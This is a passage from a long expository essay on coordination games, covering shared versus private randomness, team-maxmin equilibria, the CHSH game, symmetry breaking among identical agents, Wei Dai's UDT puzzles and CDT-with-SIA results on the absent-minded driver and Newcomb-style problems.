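The best plan is for each member to say heads only if both their numbers are above a cut-off α. All three then say heads if every die is above α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all say tails if at least two dice are at or below α, because each member sees two of the three dice and so must see a low one. That has probability 3α² − 2α³. The Devil will choose the less likely side, so the team should make the two probabilities equal, which requires

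α³ − 3α + 1 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is α = 2cos 80°, or about 0.3473. The team then wins with probability (1 − α)³ ≈ 0.2781, about 11% more often than if Claude acted separately. The three members all agree 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% when Claude acts separately, and the Devil matches them in half of the cases where they agree.

Proving that no plan does better takes more work. For each value x that one die might show, let f(x) be the chance that all three members say heads and g(x) the chance that all three say tails. The plan's overall chances are the averages of f and g. If we plot each pair (f(x), g(x)) as a point on a graph, the average lies inside the region these points span, so some point on a straight line between two of them is at least as good for both heads and tails. The team can therefore replace the die with a biased coin that selects one of those two values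 of x, without lowering either chance.

Once the team has done this for every die, each member sees one of four pairs of coin results and needs a rule that assigns heads or tails to each pair. There are 4,096 combinations of rules, and the biases of the three coins can also vary. Brice and colleagues used Z3, a program that solves systems of constraints, to find that the highest value any combination can reach is 0.2781.

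### Existence, difficulty and larger teams

The same reasoning applies to any game between a team and one opponent in which it is fixed who can see each die. If the Devil has k actions, the team never needs more than k different values of each die. A known prior is like an opponent with one action, so one value of each die is enough, which agrees with the averaging argument. A die that the Devil can also see doesn't help the team, because the team could fix it at its most favourable value.

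A best plan always exists. It may involve irrational numbers, as α does, but the length of its description grows at most exponentially with that of the game. Finding it can be very hard. Deciding whether a team can reach a given payoff takes at most exponential memory and is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

The problem is somewhat easier if each player sees only a few dice. But even for two team members with one private die each, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The same complexity bounds apply to working out which members should get which dice.

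Larger teams make little use of pairwise dice. A team of four has six dice, but its best plan is to split into two pairs, each with one shared coin, and ignore the other four dice. The team wins 1/4 of the time. In a team of five, two members use a shared coin and the other three use the cut-off plan, and the team wins about 13.9% of the time.

Brice and colleagues conjecture that a team of any size does best by splitting into pairs, with one trio if the number is odd. They have verified this for up to seven members. If the conjecture is true in general, ten members with all 45 pairwise dice would win 1/32 of the time, compared with 1/1,024 if they acted separately and 1/2 if all ten saw a single coin.

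### What a team loses by acting independently

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller had already studied teams without shared randomness in 1997. Their solution, the team-maxmin equilibrium, is the set of independent mixed strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff against an adversary. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the best Nash equilibrium for the team. Other equilibria can be far worse. In the three-member game, it is an equilibrium for Ada and Claude to say heads while Bertrand and the Devil say tails, even though the team never wins, because no member can change this alone.

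Basilico and colleagues compare the team-maxmin payoff with the payoff the team could guarantee if a device chose a joint action at random and told each member their part. They define the price of uncorrelation as the ratio of the second payoff to the first. If the team has t members with m actions each, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most m^(t−1).

Suppose one member plays each action as often as in the best correlated plan, and every other member independently chooses with equal probability among the actions that plan gives them. A joint action that had probability p under the correlated plan now has probability at least p/m^(t−1). Because no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least 1/m^(t−1) of its guarantee, whatever the adversary does.

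Matching games reach this limit. If all t members of a team must match an opponent's choice among m actions, the team wins with probability 1/m with a common source of randomness and 1/m^t without one. The ratio of these probabilities is 4 for Ada, Bertrand and Claude, and 1,000 for four members with ten actions each. In other games the ratio can be 1, so shared randomness doesn't help even though there is an opponent.

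Shared randomness also makes the best plan easier to find, because it turns the team's problem into a linear program. This is solvable in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, although that table grows exponentially with the number of members. Even good approximations are hard to compute when members have no shared randomness. Later work extends both cases to games with several moves. Qiu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games*, look for correlated plans when members can coordinate only before play begins. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Randomise alone, reach as a team*, study teams whose members have only private randomness and try to steer a game into a target state.

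### Why correlated observations don't replace a shared number

Players without a common coin may still see correlated signals. Suppose Ada and Bertrand each hold a long list of fair bits, and each of Ada's bits matches Bertrand's corresponding bit 90% of the time. Without communication, they can't produce a fair bit on which they agree more than 90% of the time, however many bits they combine.

Combining bits usually makes the players agree less often. If each player takes the majority of their first three bits, the results agree only 86.4% of the time, and if each records whether their first two bits are the same, they agree 82% of the time. The two lists are partly matching sets of coin tosses with no true value behind them, so averaging does not help as it does when people estimate a fixed quantity.

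Whatever rules Ada and Bertrand use to turn their lists into single fair bits, those bits can agree at most 90% of the time. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the correlation between Ada's bit and Bertrand's is the chance that they agree minus the chance that they differ, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Any rule that turns a list into a single bit is a weighted sum of products of bits from the list, plus a constant term that is zero if the result is fair. The product of k of Ada's bits has a correlation of 0.8^k with Bertrand's corresponding product, and products of different sets of bits are uncorrelated. Single bits therefore have the highest correlation, and no weighting of the products can raise it above 0.8.

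The maximal correlation is the highest correlation that two players can get by processing their separate observations. *Non interactive simulation of correlated distributions is decidable* (2017) traces the problem of simulating correlated distributions to Hans Witsenhausen, who showed in 1975 that players who want normally distributed numbers with a given correlation can approximate them if and only if that correlation is no higher than the maximal correlation.

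Two years earlier, Péter Gács and János Körner had asked how many identical fair bits two players can extract from correlated observations. Players whose observations are bits that agree 90% of the time can extract none. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) explains that Gács and Körner's measure of common information is positive only if some non-constant function of one player's observation always equals some function of the other's. For example, two players who see different parts of the same playing card may both be able to tell whether it is red or black. There is generally no such function for slightly noisy measurements of the same quantity. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of normally distributed measurements, for which no such function exists unless they are perfectly correlated.

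These limits lead to a stronger version of Claim 1 that Taylor doesn't discuss. Suppose her players have unlimited pairs of bits that agree 90% of the time. As before, any sensible plan has some u at which player 1 chooses Y exactly half the time. Player 1's action is then a fair bit, and player 2's action can match it at most 90% of the time, however often player 2 chooses Y. The players therefore lose at least 0.1 at that u, however accurate their readings are. If the bits agree with probability q ≥ 1/2, the loss is at least 1 − q. Setting q to 1/2 gives Taylor's original bound.

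So the players can guarantee nearly zero loss only if they share a number almost perfectly. Ada could send Bertrand one of her bits, but she would have to do so before they choose.

### A counterexample from control theory

Shared randomness also has limits. Control theorists study systems in which several controllers act on separate observations. In 2007, Venkat Anantharam and Vivek Borkar asked whether shared randomness could let two controllers produce every pattern of behaviour in which neither controller's action reveals anything about the other's observation. This requirement, called the no-signalling condition, comes from physics.

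Their counterexample, reproduced by Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, has two players who each see 0 or 1 and choose 0, 1 or 2. Player 1 is equally likely to choose each action, and player 2's action must then be as follows:

| Player 1 sees | Player 2 sees | If player 1 chooses 0 | If player 1 chooses 1 | If player 1 chooses 2 |
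|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each player uses all three actions equally often whatever either player sees, so the actions carry no message. But no value of a shared random number can satisfy the whole table. Suppose the random numbers are fixed and player 1 chooses 0 on seeing 0. By the last two rows, player 2 must then choose 1 on seeing 1 and 2 on seeing 0. By the first row, player 1 must choose 1 on seeing 1. The second row then requires player 2 to choose 0 on seeing 0, which contradicts the earlier choice of 2. Starting from either of player 1's other two actions also leads to a contradiction.

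Anantharam and Borkar saw this as a limitation of shared randomness. Dhingra and Kulkarni reply that the no-signalling condition may be too permissive. They construct a similar pattern that satisfies the condition, and show that players could produce it if a mediator saw both observations, or if one player sent the other a message. The pattern has the same statistics either way, so it's impossible to tell from them whether anybody communicated. Dhingra and Kulkarni leave open which patterns players can produce without communicating.

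### Entangled particles in the CHSH game

Quantum mechanics allows some patterns of answers that a shared random number can't produce. The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit, without communicating. They win by giving different answers if both received 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. It is a common-payoff game with a known prior, under which the four combinations of received bits are equally likely.

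If both always answer 0, they win in three of the four cases. No fixed plan wins in all four. To do so, player 2's answer to 0 would have to match both of player 1's answers, so those two answers would be the same. But player 2's answer to 1 would have to match one of them and differ from the other, which is impossible if they are the same. By the averaging argument, shared randomness can't raise the average above 3/4. This limit is a form of the CHSH inequality, which Dhingra and Kulkarni use to prove that no shared number can produce their own pattern.

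Suppose each player holds one of two entangled photons, which are particles of light prepared together. Each measures their photon with a filter set at an angle that depends on the bit they received, and answers 0 if the photon passes through and 1 if it doesn't. For a suitably prepared pair, their answers agree with probability cos²(d), where d is the difference between the angles. Player 1 uses 0° on receiving 0 and 45° on receiving 1. Player 2 uses 22.5° on receiving 0 and −22.5° on receiving 1.

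The angles differ by 67.5° when both players receive 1, and by 22.5° in the other three cases. The players therefore win with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854, in every case. This is the highest probability possible under quantum mechanics, a limit known as Tsirelson's bound. The players can't send a message this way, because each player's answer is 0 half the time whatever the other does.

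The game also separates the average from the guarantee:

| What the players have | Highest average chance of winning | Highest guarantee for every pair of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Private coins only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A shared random number | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Entangled particles | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Any no-signalling pattern | 1 | 1 |

With private coins, the players cannot guarantee a win probability above 1/2. To do so, each player would have to favour one answer for each bit, and those favoured answers would form a fixed plan that wins in all four cases. No such plan exists. With a shared number, the players can pick at random among four plans that each fail in a different case. The shared number therefore improves only the guarantee, as in Taylor's game, while entanglement also improves the average, even though the prior is known.

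The averaging argument doesn't apply to entangled players because they have no hidden number to fix in advance. Taylor's players could use entangled particles as a source of shared coin tosses by agreeing to measure them at the same angle. If they instead chose their angles according to their readings, the earlier proof that their loss can't shrink faster than √ε would not apply, because it relies on a shared number being the only link between their choices.

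### Where a shared number can come from

The simplest source of shared randomness is a number drawn before the players separate. Taylor's players could publish it, provided that u doesn't depend on it. Against the Devil, the team must keep it secret until he has chosen. If they play repeatedly, they need a new number each round, because he could work out an old one from their earlier choices. A list of 1,000 coin tosses is enough for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies.

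Players who didn't prepare a number can use a public source, such as the last digits of a share price or data from a blockchain, a public record maintained by many computers. This is easy, but a trader or someone who helps maintain the blockchain may be able to influence the result. An opponent can also read the source, so it helps against the Devil only if he has to commit before the number appears and the team can choose afterwards. It doesn't protect Taylor's players if an adversary can read the number before setting u. *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems* (Hadad and Naor, 2025) examines this kind of danger in computer networks, where the shared random string can affect the inputs that the processors receive.

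Players with conflicting interests may not trust anyone to draw the number. A correlated equilibrium can also require each player to learn only their own recommendation, which a public number doesn't allow. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trusted mediator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. In the first of its two protocols for two players, Alice gets a secret random number that determines her move. She can't tamper with the number, and can later prove that she hasn't.

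Bob's move must depend on Alice's without revealing it. Barakbayeva and colleagues use oblivious transfer, in which a receiver takes one item from a sender's list. The sender doesn't learn which item the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the others. In Aumann's plan for the game of chicken, for example, if Alice's number meant she should yield, Bob could blindly take his move from a shuffled list with one "yield" and one "stand firm". The second protocol uses short cryptographic proofs instead, and is more efficient when the players have many possible moves.

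Taylor's players don't need this secrecy, because neither would gain by knowing the other's move. If they doubt every outside source of randomness, each can toss a coin and seal the result before either reveals it. They then take heads if the two results match and tails if they don't. The outcome is fair as long as at least one coin is fair.

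## Identical agents who must act differently

Taylor's players must choose the same action, but in some other games players must choose different ones. In those games, a shared random number doesn't help players who are otherwise identical.

Suppose two copies of one program each choose A or B. Both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The copies can't communicate, they receive the same input, and nothing tells them apart. Computer scientists call this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The copies' best chance of winning depends on what they have to work with:

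| What the copies have | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| The same fixed rule and nothing else | 0 |
| A shared random number | 0 |
| Private random numbers | 1/2 |
| Labels, such as 1 and 2, and an agreed way to use them | 1 |

A shared random number alone can't make identical copies act differently, because both apply the same rule to the same number. If each copy instead uses a private random number to choose A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is 1/2. Adding a shared number can't raise this maximum, because the same limit holds for every value of that number.

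Identical copies can need private coins, even though the averaging argument shows that some fixed outcome of the tosses does at least as well as random ones. One such outcome here gives the first copy heads and the second tails. But neither copy knows whether it is the first, so, like Icard's forgetful driver, they can't carry out the fixed plan. The argument applies to Taylor's game because her two players can agree to follow different policies.

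### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter (1985) describes a larger game of this kind in *Metamagical Themas*. An oil trillionaire named Platonia writes to 20 people, each of whom may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one person does, that person gets a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody gets anything. The participants don't know who the others are, any attempt to find out cancels the offer, and the winner may not share the money.

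Hofstadter's superrational players take into account that everyone else reasons exactly as they do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they know they will all make the same choice, so they only compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, and they cooperate. This comparison doesn't help in the Platonia dilemma, because the prize is lost whether everyone sends a telegram or nobody does.

His solution is for each player to roll a die and send a telegram with probability p. The chance that exactly one of the 20 sends is

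20p(1 − p)¹⁹,

which is highest when p is 1/20. It then equals 0.95¹⁹, or about 37.7%. Nobody sends 35.8% of the time, and two or more people send the other 26.4%. With more participants, each sending with probability 1/N, the chance of success falls towards 1/e, or about 36.8%. With two participants it is 1/2, as in the XOR game, because exactly one of two people sends whenever they act differently.

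Superrational players need to randomise only when choosing the same action gives them a worse result than choosing different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, randomising doesn't help. With Hofstadter's payoffs, players who each cooperate with probability p expect a payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when they always cooperate.

Many people object that a player whose die says not to send has nothing to lose by sending anyway. Hofstadter replies that a player who would do this never really decided to obey the die. He suggests imagining a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result. As with Taylor's random cut-off, the plan works only if the players stick to it after seeing the random number.

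Players are tempted to disobey the die because only the sender gets paid. If the billion went to the whole group, the players would have a common payoff and no reason to disobey. Suppose the other 19 each send with probability 1/20. If a player sends, the group succeeds when none of the others does, with probability 0.95¹⁹. If the player doesn't send, the group succeeds when exactly one of the others does, with probability 19 × 1/20 × 0.95¹⁸. These probabilities are equal, so the player loses nothing by obeying the die.

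Hofstadter also wrote to 20 friends offering them real money in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and told them they were all about equally bright. He hoped everyone would cooperate and expected most would. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, one of them after tossing a coin. He later wished he had stated explicitly in the letter that everyone should use reason alone, but the result gives little support to the idea that intelligent people can count on each other to reason alike.

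### What names and a shared number would add

Suppose the 20 people had a list of everyone's names and could all watch one name being drawn at random. If only the person drawn sent a telegram, someone would always win, and each person's chance of winning would rise from 1.9% to 5%. Nobody would gain by disobeying, because anyone who sent a telegram out of turn would still get nothing and would stop the chosen person from winning.

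The names matter more than the draw here, because even without a random number, the first person in alphabetical order could always send. The draw only makes the plan fair, which matters to Hofstadter's players but would not matter if they shared the prize.

Names are much less useful if the players don't have the list of participants. The players could agree on a shared random rule that marks one in 20 names in a large population, and each could send a telegram if their own name is marked. But the number of marked names among the 20 participants would vary just as the number of lucky dice does, so the plan would still succeed only about 37.7% of the time.

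### Making labels out of random numbers

Players without names can create labels if they are allowed one round of messages. Each draws a random number and announces it anonymously, and the player with the highest number sends the telegram. The numbers are public by the time anyone acts, but they differ from shared randomness because each player knows which number is their own.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, analyse a game in which n identical players have n actions and must all choose different ones. If each player draws and announces k random bits, the highest possible chance of success is the chance that all n strings of bits are different:

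2^k(2^k − 1)…(2^k − n + 1) / 2^(nk).

Two identical players with one random bit each succeed in acting differently half the time, and with ten bits each they succeed 99.9% of the time. Twenty players need about 15 bits each to reach 99.4%. Patil and colleagues credit the ideas to Angluin, who proved in 1980 that anonymous processors can't break symmetry without randomness, and to Case and colleagues, who showed in 2005 how random bits help in games.

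The problem arises in practice when designers train a team of agents by trial and error, because they usually give every agent a copy of the same neural network. Agents that see the same thing then behave in the same way. Patil and colleagues rank the agents randomly at every step. Each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 that the whole team can see, and a mask hides from it any information about teammates with lower numbers. Every agent still gets full information about the tasks. The top-ranked agent therefore acts on the tasks alone, while lower-ranked agents can adjust to those above them.

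They compared this method with seven others in the XOR game and its three-player version. They tested each trained policy in two ways, either always taking the action it rated most likely or drawing an action at random from its probabilities:

| Method | Two players, most likely action | Two players, random draw | Three players, most likely action | Three players, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
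| Six methods with a shared policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Random ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same network without the mask | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Agents acting in a fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores of 0 and 0.5 are the theoretical results for a fixed rule and private fair coins, respectively. The score of 0.22 is the probability, 6/27, that three players choosing at random all pick different actions.

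In the last method, MAT, agents act in a fixed order, and each takes the earlier choices into account. Patil and colleagues at one point describe their own method as the only one to reach a perfect score, but their results show that MAT does too. The fixed order labels the agents, so MAT doesn't need a random ranking. Patil and colleagues object that truly identical agents would first have to agree on the order, which raises the same problem.

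The random ranking makes a solution possible, but training doesn't always find it. When Patil and colleagues trained two players to choose among three actions and then added a third player, the team failed every time. MAT succeeded 44% of the time in this test when it drew its actions at random. With five players and five actions, random play succeeds 3.8% of the time, and the new method failed to learn even with extra rewards.

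Agents in richer settings may not need the ranking, because they already see different things. In a simulated food-gathering task, a team trained with four agents worked with two to eight, and the version without the mask did about as well as the version with it.

In a simplified version of the video game *StarCraft*, a team using the mask trained on one battle and then won 49.7% of the time in a larger one. The team never won the larger battle without the mask, or when dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, replaced the ranking. Patil and colleagues conclude that the structure of the randomness matters, not just its presence. But the ranking lowered the win rate in the original battle from 100% to 83.2%, and they tested only this one pair of battles. The agents in a battle also aren't in identical positions, so the result is weaker evidence about breaking symmetry than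 the XOR game is.

### Wei Dai's numbered copies

Agents with labels don't need random numbers to act differently, but their decision theory must let them use the labels. Wei Dai found a problem in which UDT1, his first version of updateless decision theory, seemed not to allow this.

An experimenter copies an agent, tells one copy "1" and the other "2", and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. If their choices differ, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

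A UDT1 agent picks an output for the input it has received. In McAllister's formal version, it has a "mathematical intuition" M(X, Y, E), which is the probability that events will follow history E if the agent returns output Y on input X. The agent calculates the expected utility of each output,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E)·U(E),

where the sum runs over all the possible histories, and returns the output with the highest value.

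Copy 1 must therefore judge what its own choice of A would imply about copy 2. Wei Dai considered two answers. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and the agent expects to get $0 either way. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options seem to be worth $10. The agent has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first option, A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

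UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole map from inputs to outputs before looking at the input. There are four maps:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies break it the same way, say by taking the first. They then look up different entries in that map, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

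The agent also no longer needs a view about how one copy's choice bears on the other's. In McAllister's version of UDT1.1, the intuition M(f, E) depends on the whole map f, and in this problem a map determines what both copies do. However, the agent has more options to compare. With ten possible inputs and two outputs, a UDT1.1 agent must consider 1,024 maps, whereas a UDT1 agent compares two outputs for the input it gets.

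Choosing a map from inputs to actions helps only if the copies receive different inputs. If the experimenter told both copies "1", every map would make them act alike, and their best option would again be to toss private coins.

### Can a UDT1 agent succeed?

One commenter on Wei Dai's problem replied that UDT1 could solve it with suitable beliefs. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both beliefs are true. The definition of UDT1 doesn't rule out these beliefs.

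A second commenter called this cheating. A designer can make a UDT1 agent choose any action in any problem, including the worst action, by giving it suitable beliefs. It is an open question how an agent would arrive at the right beliefs without its designer working out the answer first.

The first commenter then proposed three conditions that don't mention the answer:

- The agent is certain what will follow from each output.
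- It gets the payoff it expects.
- If someone interfered with one copy and changed its output, what the agent expected to follow from that output would come true.

There are 16 ways to fill in the agent's beliefs with certainties, and only two satisfy all three conditions. Both lead to a win.

The third condition requires each copy to predict the other's actual output correctly and treat it as fixed. If both copies were going to return A, copy 1 would have to believe that returning B would win $10, so it would return B instead. The same argument rules out both returning B. The conditions therefore allow only Nash equilibria. They don't assume the answer, but they make a UDT1 agent treat a copy with a different input much as a causal decision theorist would.

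Two sets of beliefs remain, and the copies must use the same one. If copy 1 used the set in which it returns A and copy 2 used the other, both would return A and lose. The first commenter suggested that the designer could break this tie alphabetically. The second replied that a mathematical intuition should be a general method for working out consequences, not a table that someone fills in for each game. Since nothing in the problem indicates which copy will do what, he thought the agent should be uncertain, though a slight leaning one way might be enough to coordinate.

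The first commenter was right that a UDT1 agent can win, but only if its designer makes the same choice for both copies that a UDT1.1 agent makes for itself.

### When one assignment is better

To test whether UDT1 merely lacks a good way to break ties, suppose that each copy gets $20 if copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, but only $10 if they do the reverse. There is now one best map, and a UDT1.1 agent chooses it.

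A UDT1 agent that knew the copies would choose differently would now succeed too, because copy 1 would prefer A and copy 2 would prefer B. But it still has no grounds for believing this. Another participant made the point using a stricter version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove. This agent looks for statements such as "if every copy that receives 1 returns A, the payoff will be $20", but it can't easily prove them because the payoff also depends on what the copy that receives 2 does.

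The three conditions don't solve this version either. They still allow beliefs under which copy 1 returns B and copy 2 returns A, because either copy would get nothing by switching alone. The copies could therefore settle for $10 each. (Whether individually best choices lead to the group's best result is a separate problem, which also arises when nobody needs to act differently.)

The same participant gave another example to show that UDT1's difficulty isn't always about choosing between equilibria. An experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. The strict version of UDT1 can't prove what obeying will earn, since the other player may have a different instruction. But obeying earns more whatever the other player does, so even a causal decision theorist would obey.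 The difficulty here comes from requiring a proof of the exact payoff, and an agent that could reason about which action is better in every case would avoid it.

### Which actions count as the same

Whether two players need to match or to differ can depend on what they call their actions. Two drivers who approach each other on a road without traffic rules need to make the same choice if they call their options left and right. If the road runs from east to west and they call their options the north side and the south side, they need to make different choices, even though the cars end up in the same places.

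Standard game theory treats games that differ only in the names of their actions as the same game, because renaming actions doesn't change their outcomes. But a player who reasons "whatever I choose, the other will choose too" can always succeed under one set of names and always fail under another. A superrational theory must therefore specify which of one player's actions corresponds to which of another's. The claim that a shared coin is useless in the XOR game also depends on this correspondence. If the labels on one copy's buttons were swapped, the copies could win every time without a coin by pressing the same letter.

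In many games, players can tell their actions apart by the payoffs. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma plays the same role for both players, whatever they call it, and in the high/low game, high and low have different payoffs. Taylor's players can also tell their actions apart near a tie, because only Y's payoff is uncertain. In Wei Dai's game, the payoffs are symmetric between A and B, so only the labels distinguish them.

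Copies of one program read the labels in the same way, but players with different programs may not. Suppose the experimenter calls the players ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. One program might put clubs first because it comes first in the alphabet, while another might put spades first because it ranks higher in bridge. Either map would work if both programs used it, but they would choose different ones. If each program independently uses the more popular map with probability q, the players win with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is 82% when q is 0.9 and 50%, no better than private coins, when the maps are equally popular.

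This is part of zero-shot coordination, in which players trained separately must work together the first time they meet. A plan that is best for players who trained together may be a poor choice for strangers. For example, suppose two players each choose one of three actions. They get 10 if they match on either of the first two, 9 if they match on the third, and nothing if they don't match. Players with common names for the actions can agree on one of the first two and get 10. Players without common names have no shared way to tell those two apart, so if they chose between them, they would match only half the time and average 5. They do better to choose the third action, which both can identify from its payoff, and get 9.

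## Whether individually best choices add up to the group's best

Wei Dai's two copies could settle for $10 each when $20 was available, because neither could gain by switching alone. Players who both choose low in the high/low game are stuck for the same reason. In her 2016 paper *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, Taylor examined how well a group can do when each member makes the individually best choice. Her theorem is about a single agent without memory, who resembles a team with one goal.

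### One forgetful agent as a team

Taylor's agent moves through a series of states until it reaches a final state with a payoff. In each state before that, it receives an observation and takes an action, which leads to another state with known probabilities. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on its current observation. Each of its decisions is like that of a separate player, and all these players get the same payoff.

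The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at each exit the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Taking the first exit scores 0, taking the second scores 4, and driving past both scores 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit has an expected score of 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3.

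A driver at an exit who follows causal decision theory (CDT) needs to know how likely that exit is to be the first. Taylor uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which the probability of being in a state is proportional to the expected number of times the agent will be in it, counting only states that fit the current observation. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. The probabilities of being at the first and second exits are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2/3, or 60% and 40%.

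Philosophers also call this rule thirding, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier awakening. On average a third of her awakenings follow heads, so a thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3 on waking.

The driver can now compare the two actions at this exit, assuming that they will continue with probability 2/3 at the other:

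| | If this is the first exit (60%) | If this is the second exit (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| **Continue** | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the best plan. Taylor's theorem generalizes this to every globally optimal policy. Every action such a policy might take after an observation has the highest expected payoff according to CDT with SIA, a property Taylor calls local optimality.

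To prove it, suppose a policy sometimes uses action b after some observation, although CDT with SIA rates action a higher. We can shift a small probability δ from b to a. The agent may see this observation several times, but the chance that the shift changes two or more of its actions is of order δ², which is negligible when δ is small. The payoff therefore changes by about δ times the sum, over all states with this observation, of

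(expected visits to the state) × (gain from taking a instead of b there once).

SIA probabilities are proportional to expected visits, so this sum is positive whenever CDT with SIA prefers a. The shift would then improve the policy, so the policy wasn't globally optimal.

### A driver who always exits

The converse is false, as Wei Dai pointed out with a variant in which the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The expected payoff is now 1 − p + 2p², so the best plan is to always continue.

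Yet always exiting is locally optimal too. A driver with this policy never reaches the second exit and is therefore certain that this is the first. Exiting yields 1, while continuing just this once would yield 0, because the driver would expect to exit at the next opportunity. The driver therefore exits and gets half of the available payoff.

Wei Dai considered this reasoning absurd. The two exits look the same, so the driver will make the same decision at both. A UDT1 agent takes this into account and continues. So does an agent who follows evidential decision theory and assigns probabilities differently from SIA, as Caspar Oesterheld showed in a comment on Taylor's theorem. This agent works out how likely each complete trip is under a policy, then divides that probability equally among the decisions in the trip. The division cancels out when the agent adds up the payoffs, leaving the expected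 payoff a planner would calculate before the trip.

Oesterheld's version still considers one observation at a time and holds the policy for every other observation fixed. Because Wei Dai's two copies receive different numbers, it wouldn't get them out of the $10 arrangement. UDT1.1 would, because it selects the policy for all observations at once.

Local optimality also allows policies that do worse than nearby ones. In Wei Dai's variant, a driver who continues with probability 1/4 thinks there is an 80% chance that this is the first exit. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 0.8, so CDT with SIA allows the policy. But its payoff before the trip is 0.875, the lowest of any policy. The condition depends only on the slope of the payoff, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

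### Predictors and imperfect copies

Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a version of Taylor's theorem in 1997, for problems in which every decision is made by an exact copy of the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this result to problems where something else, such as a prediction, depends on the agent's policy.

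In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Under CDT, the agent should normally take both, since the contents are already fixed. But if the agent might be a simulation run by the predictor, its choice could cause the predictor to put the money there. If the agent is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box has an expected value $499,500 higher than taking both.

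If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, we can imagine that it runs a simulation half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. A thirder then assigns a probability of 1/3 to being simulated, so taking one box is still worth about $333,000 more than taking both.

A more complicated example shows how many policies CDT can permit. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if neither testifies, 2 if both do, 5 if only she does, and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first occasion, and counts as staying silent only if she does so both times. Dorothea believes that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will do so on each occasion with probability

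1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea would assign probability 6/7 to being simulated.

Three policies are then consistent with CDT. Staying silent about 88% of the time is the best of all policies, worth about 2.19. Always testifying is worth 2.08. Staying silent about 36% of the time is the worst policy Dorothea could choose, worth only 1.68.

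A finite number of simulations can't produce every kind of dependence, so Cooper and colleagues also give a general rule. Under this rule, the agent weights its probability of being some other part of the world by how strongly that part responds to its policy. Whenever the response varies smoothly, the best policy is always consistent with CDT, and the consistent policies are again those that no small change improves to first order.

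Cooper and colleagues show that no sensible rule always works if the response can be discontinuous. They construct a problem whose only best policy is inconsistent with CDT under every rule that has the agent give some probability to being an exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. Their result assumes that separate decisions are randomized independently once the policies are fixed, and they show that it fails without this assumption.

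### Why an agent might settle for a local optimum

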